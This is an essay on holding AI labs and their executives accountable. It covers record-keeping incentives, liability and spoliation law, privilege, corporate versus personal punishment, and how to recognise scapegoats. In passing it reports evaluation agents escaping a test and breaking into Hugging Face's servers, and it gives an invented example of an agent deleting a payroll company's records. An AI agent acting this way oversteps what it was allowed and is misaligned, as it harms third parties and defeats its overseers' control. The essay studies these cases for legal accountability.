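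*The Impact of Freedom of Information on Whitehall*, an article based on two years of research, concluded that the feared effect on candour and record-keeping "has not materialized". Government records have got worse, but Democratic Audit's *Disruptive or beneficial?* attributes this to the chaos of emails and mobile phones. Officials may even have become more serious about keeping records, according to Civil Service World's *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*. A committee of MPs found very limited evidence of harm but accepted that there might be a problem, "at least of perception", according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims*.

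These studies rely heavily on interviews, and people who avoid leaving records have an obvious reason not to tell a researcher. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry published messages from August 2020 in which Ken Thomson, a senior Scottish official, reminded colleagues that their chat was open to information requests and told them where to find the "clear chat" button. This one example does not outweigh 120 interviews, but interviews are likely to miss such evidence.

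The findings also fit the model. Officials told the researchers that any one piece of advice was unlikely to be requested, so p was low. Disclosure usually led to embarrassment rather than a fine, so E was low too. Governments also need files to function when ministers and staff change. The studies give good reason to doubt that openness alone will make labs keep fewer records, but they do not show what happens when a document could end an executive's career or wipe out her savings.

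### Does documentation protect careful developers?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that thorough documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible AI developers. If that is right, responsible labs will keep records out of self-interest.

Part of their evidence comes from nuclear power, where Decker and Rauhut consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and concluded that good records of governance could significantly reduce an operator's liability and help it get insurance. That conclusion rests on informed opinion rather than a comparison of how operators with good and bad records fared in court. US law also caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, which limits how much a damaging memo can cost a power company, but AI labs have no such cap.

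The paper's main legal precedent is a 1932 case in which a US court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, even though most tugs did not carry one. Kierans and colleagues use the case to argue that courts can hold labs to voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, whether or not most labs follow them. Their reading is reasonable, but the case does not show that records help defendants. If the tug's owner had written in a memo that radios were cheap and useful but not worth the trouble, the memo would have helped the other side.

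They also suggest that many labs may already be breaching a duty of care because they seem to have no plan for halting a dangerous project. A lab that agreed would have a reason not to record that it lacked such a plan. The paper answers the objections that documentation would slow progress, that voluntary standards are unenforceable and that AI systems are too opaque to document, but it does not address the possibility that a record might incriminate the company that wrote it.

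Keeping a record probably helps a lab that is confident it acted well. In the model, the lab with a 90% chance of showing reasonable care gains 3.6 from its record. A written explanation might also have helped Carlos Abarca of TSB. But a lab cannot be sure how others will judge its reasons after a disaster.

One of the paper's proposals, capping liability for developers that pass a safety certification, would make good records more valuable. In the model, raising D from 20 to just over 25 would persuade the lab with a 60% chance of showing reasonable care to keep records. For the lab with a 30% chance, D would have to exceed 100. Rewards can therefore persuade borderline labs, but the worst labs would need much larger ones.

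Careful labs' records might still put pressure on careless labs to keep their own. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent, even sellers of mediocre goods have reason to reveal their quality. An investigator could likewise assume the worst about a lab that has no record, if she knew the lab could have kept one and the law allowed that inference.

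### Penalties for missing records

The strongest precedent comes from finance. US securities rules require brokers to keep their business messages, and in December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because staff had discussed business over WhatsApp and personal email and the firm did not keep the messages. The SEC's penalties against more than 100 firms for similar failures have since passed $2 billion. The SEC did not have to prove what the missing messages contained.

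A duty to keep messages does not make anyone write them, and people can talk instead. A law for AI labs would have to require a record of certain decisions and specify what it must contain. Otherwise, a lab could comply by writing "Approved". Regulators would also need to check the records against a list of those decisions that the lab's executives do not control.

Rules against destroying evidence (spoliation) normally apply only once a company should expect a lawsuit. Under the US federal rule that Berman describes, courts can impose sanctions for lost electronic data only if the company did not make a reasonable effort to keep the data and nobody can recover it or get it from another source. An adverse inference generally also requires proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. A lab could argue that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit when it deleted messages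 about an alert that seemed minor.

Whether a company can legally destroy records can depend on whether a lawsuit has begun. In 2002, a judge in the Australian state of Victoria found that British American Tobacco's local subsidiary had destroyed thousands of documents in 1998, after earlier smoking cases had ended and before Rolah McCabe, who had lung cancer, sued. He struck out the company's defence, but an appeals court reversed him. It held that companies could destroy documents before a case began unless this amounted to perverting the course of justice or contempt of court. Victoria responded in 2006 by making it a crime to destroy documents reasonably likely to be needed in a future case, if the aim is to keep them from being used in it.

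US obstruction law is broader than the spoliation rules in one respect, because a person can be imprisoned for up to 20 years for destroying or falsifying a record to impede a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. Since individuals face the penalty, a company can less easily treat it as a business cost. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and never writing a record is not the same as destroying one.

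Adverse inferences also work better against companies than against executives. A jury can reasonably assume that Google's deleted chats were bad for Google. It would be unfair to assume they were bad for an executive who had no control over the deletion settings and whose messages might have cleared her.

The law could instead make the lab prove that it acted carefully. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a developer refused, the court would have presumed that the developer had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

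If the law treats a missing record as harshly as a damning one, S equals E, and the condition for keeping the record becomes B + pg(D + E) > 0. This holds whenever the record has any everyday value, so the lab keeps records of even its worst decisions, but it then has a reason to make them flattering. Penalties for false records, and evaluators who compare records with raw test data, would therefore become more important.

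A presumption of fault would be too harsh on individuals, particularly in criminal cases. The UK dropped a similar rule for senior bank managers. It would be fairer to apply the presumption to the company and penalise an executive only for failing to make a record she was personally required to make.

### Separating decisions from legal advice

A lab could keep its decision record as an ordinary business document and put legal advice, such as whether the release might breach a contract, in a separate note. A law could confirm that the required record is never privileged, even if a lawyer drafted it.

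The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice would probably object that uncertainty about privilege discourages companies from seeking legal advice. That is a fair objection to the Meta rulings, since lawyers can hardly predict what is confidential when courts disagree about the same four documents. A fixed list of what goes in the record would be more predictable than arguing afterwards over whether the crime-fraud exception applies. But an executive could still call a lawyer and rewrite her reasons before the record existed.

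### Protected safety records

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error or near miss to an outside patient safety organisation, and people suing the hospital then generally cannot obtain that analysis or use it in court. They can still get the patient's medical records, so the hospital cannot conceal the treatment by sending the organisation a copy of the chart.

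In the model, this protection makes E smaller, so more documents are worth keeping. It also gives organisations an incentive to classify too many documents as protected. A Florida hospital argued that the federal law shielded incident reports that state law required it to keep, but the state's supreme court rejected the argument in 2017.

A similar law for AI labs could protect engineers' analysis of why an agent escaped from a test, while letting investigators examine the decision to restart it. Some documents would be hard to classify, such as the advice OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June, which both explained a security alert and let the run continue. The law could settle such cases by protecting only analysis that staff write after a decision takes effect, not the material the decision relied on.

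## Should one person answer for a decision that many people made?

One named person should have to explain a safety decision, but she need not take all the blame. A court can hold a company liable and also penalise the people inside it who were at fault. Writers on AI disagree mainly about whether it matters more to hold the company liable or to penalise those people. Both are harder to do when an AI system does something that no human intended.

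### Why punish people?

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) wants AI executives to worry about going to prison. Courts jail drunk drivers because drinking greatly raises the chance of an accident. He argues that people who test dangerous models for money without proper safeguards should expect the same treatment. He does not trust the Trump administration to run a good regulator, so he looks to state prosecutors using existing laws.

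The comparison with drunk driving is of limited help. A court can convict a drunk driver who hits nobody, because the law limits the alcohol in a driver's blood and only one person is at the wheel. No law sets a comparable standard for testing a model, and it may be unclear who at a lab made the decision.

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) draws on his experience as co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. He writes that personal liability at Nutrafol made him worry about dangers that were not on any checklist and make sure that problems reached him early. AI executives, he argues, can earn billions from risky decisions without risking anything themselves, while their companies treat fines as an expense. He wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release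 a dangerous system, underfund their safety teams or hide problems, but not for every failure.

US food and drug law covers supplements, so Tsetis was subject to the rule under which a court convicted John Park over rodents in a warehouse. But Tsetis's evidence is his own account of his good conduct. He also hopes that liability will make the public trust AI, which would help the companies he invests in.

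His argument about fines is stronger. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a published framework. Larger fines affect executives who own shares, but only in proportion to their stake, whereas an executive would serve all of a prison sentence herself. Suppose an executive owns 1% of a lab, and releasing a model a month early makes the lab worth $2 billion more. Her stake gains $20 million. If the early release carries a one in ten chance of a $1 billion fine, her share of the expected fine is $1 million. At those odds, the fine would have to be $20 billion to cancel her gain.

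McCarthy (2020) describes the case of the drug company Merck, which sold about $11 billion of the painkiller Vioxx. By one estimate, the drug killed at least 60,000 people. Merck paid its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, nearly $40 million in his last year. The company paid a fine and pleaded guilty to one count over its marketing of the drug, but prosecutors charged no individual, so they never had to establish what Gilmartin had known.

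Longer prison sentences may still matter less than Baker hopes. Braithwaite reads the research as showing that detection helps deter corporate crime, but that larger financial penalties may not do so by themselves. That research does not settle how executives respond to prison, but it gives some reason to work on identifying who made a decision before debating the sentence.

### Why punish the company?

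*Making the Buck Stop*, a chapter in Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite's *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993), describes several limits of prosecuting individuals. Prosecutors have too many cases, outsiders can't see who was in charge, and a company may shelter suspects or replace them. The people who committed an offence may also not be the ones who could prevent another. If OpenAI had dismissed the on-call staff who let a run continue on 27 June, its rules on stopping runs would have remained unclear.

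Rules that depend on finding a guilty person are also hard to apply to an AI system's acts. Under US federal law, a company is guilty if an employee is, and under the new UK test, it is guilty if a senior manager is. Combining what several employees knew does not make the company guilty if none of them had the necessary intent. Breaking into a computer is typically a crime when someone does it knowingly and without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but no human is known to have intended the break-in.

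*Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) identifies an even more basic problem: liability requires an act, and the law assumes that only people act. Diamantis had already warned in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that companies would become increasingly immune from liability as algorithms took over employees' work.

Petrin is less worried. He thinks real gaps in responsibility are possible but probably rare, because harm can generally be traced to a company's failure to design, test or supervise its system properly. He makes exceptions for harm that nobody taking reasonable care could have foreseen, and for offences that require intent or knowledge that no human had.

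The Hugging Face break-in seems to fall under the second exception if treated as a hacking crime. There may be no gap in civil law, because Hugging Face could have tried to sue for negligence. According to Slabe, it instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company. Diamantis's warning is therefore strongest for crimes, and Petrin's confidence is better founded for damages.

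Abbott and Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* explores the more radical option of convicting the AI itself when it acts autonomously and no human criminal can be found behind it. But a model has no money or freedom of its own to lose, so any penalty that hurt would have to fall on its owner.

### The AI as an employee

A simpler solution is to treat a company's AI as one of its workers. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) would call an algorithm "employed" if a company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would be liable for any harm the algorithm caused, just as if a human employee had done the same thing. OpenAI ran the agents and wanted the test results, so it would probably have employed them in this sense.

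The AI's state of mind is harder to establish. Slabe explains that Diamantis would let courts infer it from a pattern of harmful conduct, but objects that such a pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove. Proving a pattern might have been easier than usual in the Hugging Face attack, since investigators found that about 700 agents had joined it. Slabe also objects that a company would be equally guilty of its agents' conduct whether or not it had taken precautions.

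An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further, proposing to ask whether the AI had intent even if nobody at the company did. It would treat OpenAI as though the company itself had hacked Hugging Face. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis set out criteria for such schemes and concluded that most of the available ones failed to meet them.

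Under either approach, a court could convict a lab without anyone learning who approved the restart on 7 July. That would make prosecution easier, but the human decisions would be as hard to trace as before.

### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe's proposed offence would subject those decisions to closer scrutiny. He adapts it from the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud. Under the UK offence, prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

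For AI, prosecutors would have to prove that:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, whatever the system knew or intended
- the defendant had developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because it has the evidence. He rejects liability without a defence because it would punish careful labs along with negligent ones and weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express.

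In a trial over Hugging Face, prosecutors would first have to show that the damage exceeded the threshold, and it might not have. OpenAI would then have to justify running the evaluations without monitoring the models' reasoning, and restarting them after the outage. It would be hard to do this without documents or witnesses, which would also reveal the names of the people involved. A lab that had kept no record of its reasons would struggle to meet the burden of proof, so the offence would also give labs a reason to keep records.

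But only the company would be convicted, and its shareholders would pay any fine, which is Baker and Tsetis's complaint. Slabe answers that a conviction also harms officers' careers and reputations, and that a court could order a lab to withdraw a model or reform its safety programme under supervision. He doesn't oppose personal liability in principle. As a policy adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which officers can face up to 25 years in prison.

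The defence could also become a formality. Braithwaite describes compliance consultants who work from checklists and bring little lasting improvement. In one set of 255 US settlements with companies, only 55 required the company to evaluate whether its compliance programme worked. Written procedures are not evidence that anyone followed them, so a court trying a lab would need to ask whether its safeguards worked.

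Petrin expects the law to keep moving towards holding the company responsible. In the AI cases he reviews, courts have asked how an organisation designed and controlled its system, not whether the AI itself did wrong. For example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information from its website's chatbot. As AI takes over more decisions, he thinks managers should answer mainly for the systems and controls they set up, and much less for individual decisions. He also wonders whether their personal liability will remain relevant.

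This is a long-term forecast and partly a recommendation. Petrin also quotes an Australian federal court that insisted in 2026 that judgement "rests with directors, not machines". If his forecast is right, investigators will still need names, but they will more often need to know who designed an approval process than who clicked "approve".

### How to recognise a scapegoat

The strongest warning against naming one person is Braithwaite's example of two vice-presidents "responsible for going to jail". Lexchin explains that they would serve any sentence a criminal court imposed on their companies. Two interviews cannot show how common the arrangement was. But a regulator who had asked these companies for a responsible person would immediately have got a name that was useless for finding out who made decisions.

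The case of Mark Forkner shows how a large disaster can end with one fairly junior defendant. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, dealt with the US aviation officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted to avoid costly simulator sessions.

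Prosecutors said Forkner discovered in 2016 that MCAS could operate at lower speeds than he had told the officials, and then kept this from them. He had written to a colleague that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit him.

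Only one person stood trial over the 737 MAX. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to resolve a criminal charge. In that agreement, Boeing accepted responsibility for deception by two technical pilots, and prosecutors stated that senior management had not facilitated the deception. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later paid $1 million to settle civil claims that he had misled investors after the crashes, but he did not admit wrongdoing.

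Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so the acquittal does not prove that Forkner was a scapegoat. It was fair to ask him to explain what he had told officials about training. But he had not designed MCAS and could not have added a second sensor or paid for one. The trial was about his statements, so it was not going to establish who had approved the design.

A named owner is a scapegoat if she lacks the authority, information or budget to make the decision properly. An outside evaluator can check whether she has all three before anything goes wrong.

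| What the owner needs | How to test it | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Find a case in which she refused or delayed something, and check whether the refusal held | Every approval arrived on schedule |
| Information | Ask her to open the raw test results and say who objected | She has seen only slides from the team that wants the release |
| Budget | Ask whether she could order four more weeks of testing today | She would need the head of product to lend her the computers |

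The first test needs care with a new owner, who may not have had anything to refuse yet. In that case, an evaluator could stage an exercise in which the owner tries to stop a harmless run.

If the executive who owns a decision lacks something she needs to make it, whoever withheld it should answer for that part of the decision. Suppose she asks for four more weeks of tests and the chief executive refuses to pay for them. He has then decided to proceed without the tests, and the record should name him as the owner of that decision.

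Even an owner with real power may be the wrong person to blame. *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime* (Braithwaite and Fisse, 1985) draws on interviews with 30 head-office executives. Some companies it discusses nominated someone in advance to be accountable, some held the person in command responsible for everything, and others looked for whoever was at fault. Braithwaite and Fisse concluded that all three approaches could be unjust and ineffective where people decided more or less collectively. A lab's decision owner is also a nominated person, so an inquiry should start with her without assuming she is at fault.

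### Making the company investigate itself

Prosecutors find it easier to charge a company than its elusive staff, according to *Crime, Responsibility and Corporate Society*, the opening chapter of Fisse and Braithwaite's 1993 book. The company is then supposed to discipline the people at fault, but there is hardly ever a legal check that it does, and paying the fine may be cheaper. Fisse and Braithwaite propose making the company find out who was responsible and having a court check its answer.

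Under their accountability model, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company specifies in advance who is responsible for complying with the law.
2. After an offence, the company agrees, or a court orders it, to investigate, identify everyone responsible, discipline them and report back.
3. The court checks the report and whether the company treated the accused people fairly.
4. If the company refuses or produces a whitewash, the court imposes heavier penalties.

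The last step relies on what Fisse calls reactive fault, which means failing to respond responsibly once an offence has come to light. A company can be at fault in this way even if nobody can prove what its managers intended beforehand. This is useful for AI, where the original harm may involve no guilty human.

Ostrel, the invented lab whose agent deleted a payroll company's records, shows how the check might work. Ostrel reports to the court that it has dismissed the engineer who raised the agent's time limit without approval. The court's monitor checks the decision record, interviews the engineer, and learns that the head of sales was behind the change and that nobody was watching the limit. The court sends the report back, and Ostrel has to revise it to deal with the head of sales, the manager who should have been watching, and whoever let engineers change a safety limit without a second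 approval.

The engineer should be able to respond before Ostrel files its first report. Linklaters' *Maxwellisation* (2019) warns that by the time an accused employee gets a disciplinary hearing, the firm has often decided on its account of events and given it to the regulator. Fisse and Braithwaite make controlling scapegoating one of the criteria for their own model.

Companies will not do any of this without pressure. Braithwaite cites the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and John Coffee, who argue that a threat to the company motivates it to hold its own people to account. He reports that in Australian insurance cases, companies gave up evidence against individuals only once it was clear that the company would be held accountable too. The same threat can persuade a board to dismiss a powerful chief executive to whom it feels beholden. On this view, dropping corporate liability to concentrate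 on individuals would make them harder to hold accountable.

US prosecutors already use something like a weak version of the model. In deferred and non-prosecution agreements, they hold off on prosecuting a company if it cooperates and reforms. They made 18 such agreements in the ten years before the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, and 419 from then until 2016. Across 306 agreements, Braithwaite counts 414 prosecutions of individuals, which he considers a small contribution. That averages about 1.4 per agreement, but the average doesn't show how many agreements led to none.

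Repeated agreements can lose their force. According to Braithwaite, Pfizer negotiated three successive integrity agreements with US authorities, then a deferred prosecution agreement over alleged corruption in eight countries. A company that expects another agreement has little reason to identify its senior people. Frontier labs might be in a similar position if governments come to depend on their models, because a court could not credibly threaten to shut a lab down.

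The court also needs evidence from outside the company's own inquiry. Critics accused even Anton Valukas's inquiry at General Motors of sparing top management. A judge with no technical staff would struggle to tell whether a lab had blamed the right person for a failed safeguard. An evaluator who had already worked inside the lab could help, provided the lab did not choose or pay them for the inquiry.

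### Does naming an owner let the board escape?

If one executive takes the blame for a shared decision, directors can dismiss her, announce that they have dealt with the problem, and keep the deadlines and budget that caused it. TSB's board approved the failed migration, but only Carlos Abarca is known to have paid a personal penalty.

One reply is that the owner and the company can be penalised separately. The regulator penalised TSB as well as Abarca, so naming him did not spare the bank. Directors can be held accountable, though, only if the record covers their own choices. If a board approves a launch date or cuts the testing budget, the record should include the evidence, objections and votes behind that decision. The owner's record should cite the decision as a constraint she worked under.

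Braithwaite would also involve more people, since usually several could have prevented the harm. He suggests that if the executives most responsible will not cooperate, a regulator should widen the meeting to include the chair of the board, who can dismiss the chief executive. He says he saw this work as a regulator in Australia, but this is a single case, and he co-authored the model.

His other example comes from shipping. International rules aimed at companies whose ships spilled oil had almost no effect, while rules aimed at the firms that insured and certified the ships were 98% effective. A lab also depends on outsiders, such as insurers, auditors and the companies that rent it computers. If an insurer refused to cover a release until the lab had named an owner and shown that she could stop the release, the board would find the insurer harder to ignore than the owner.
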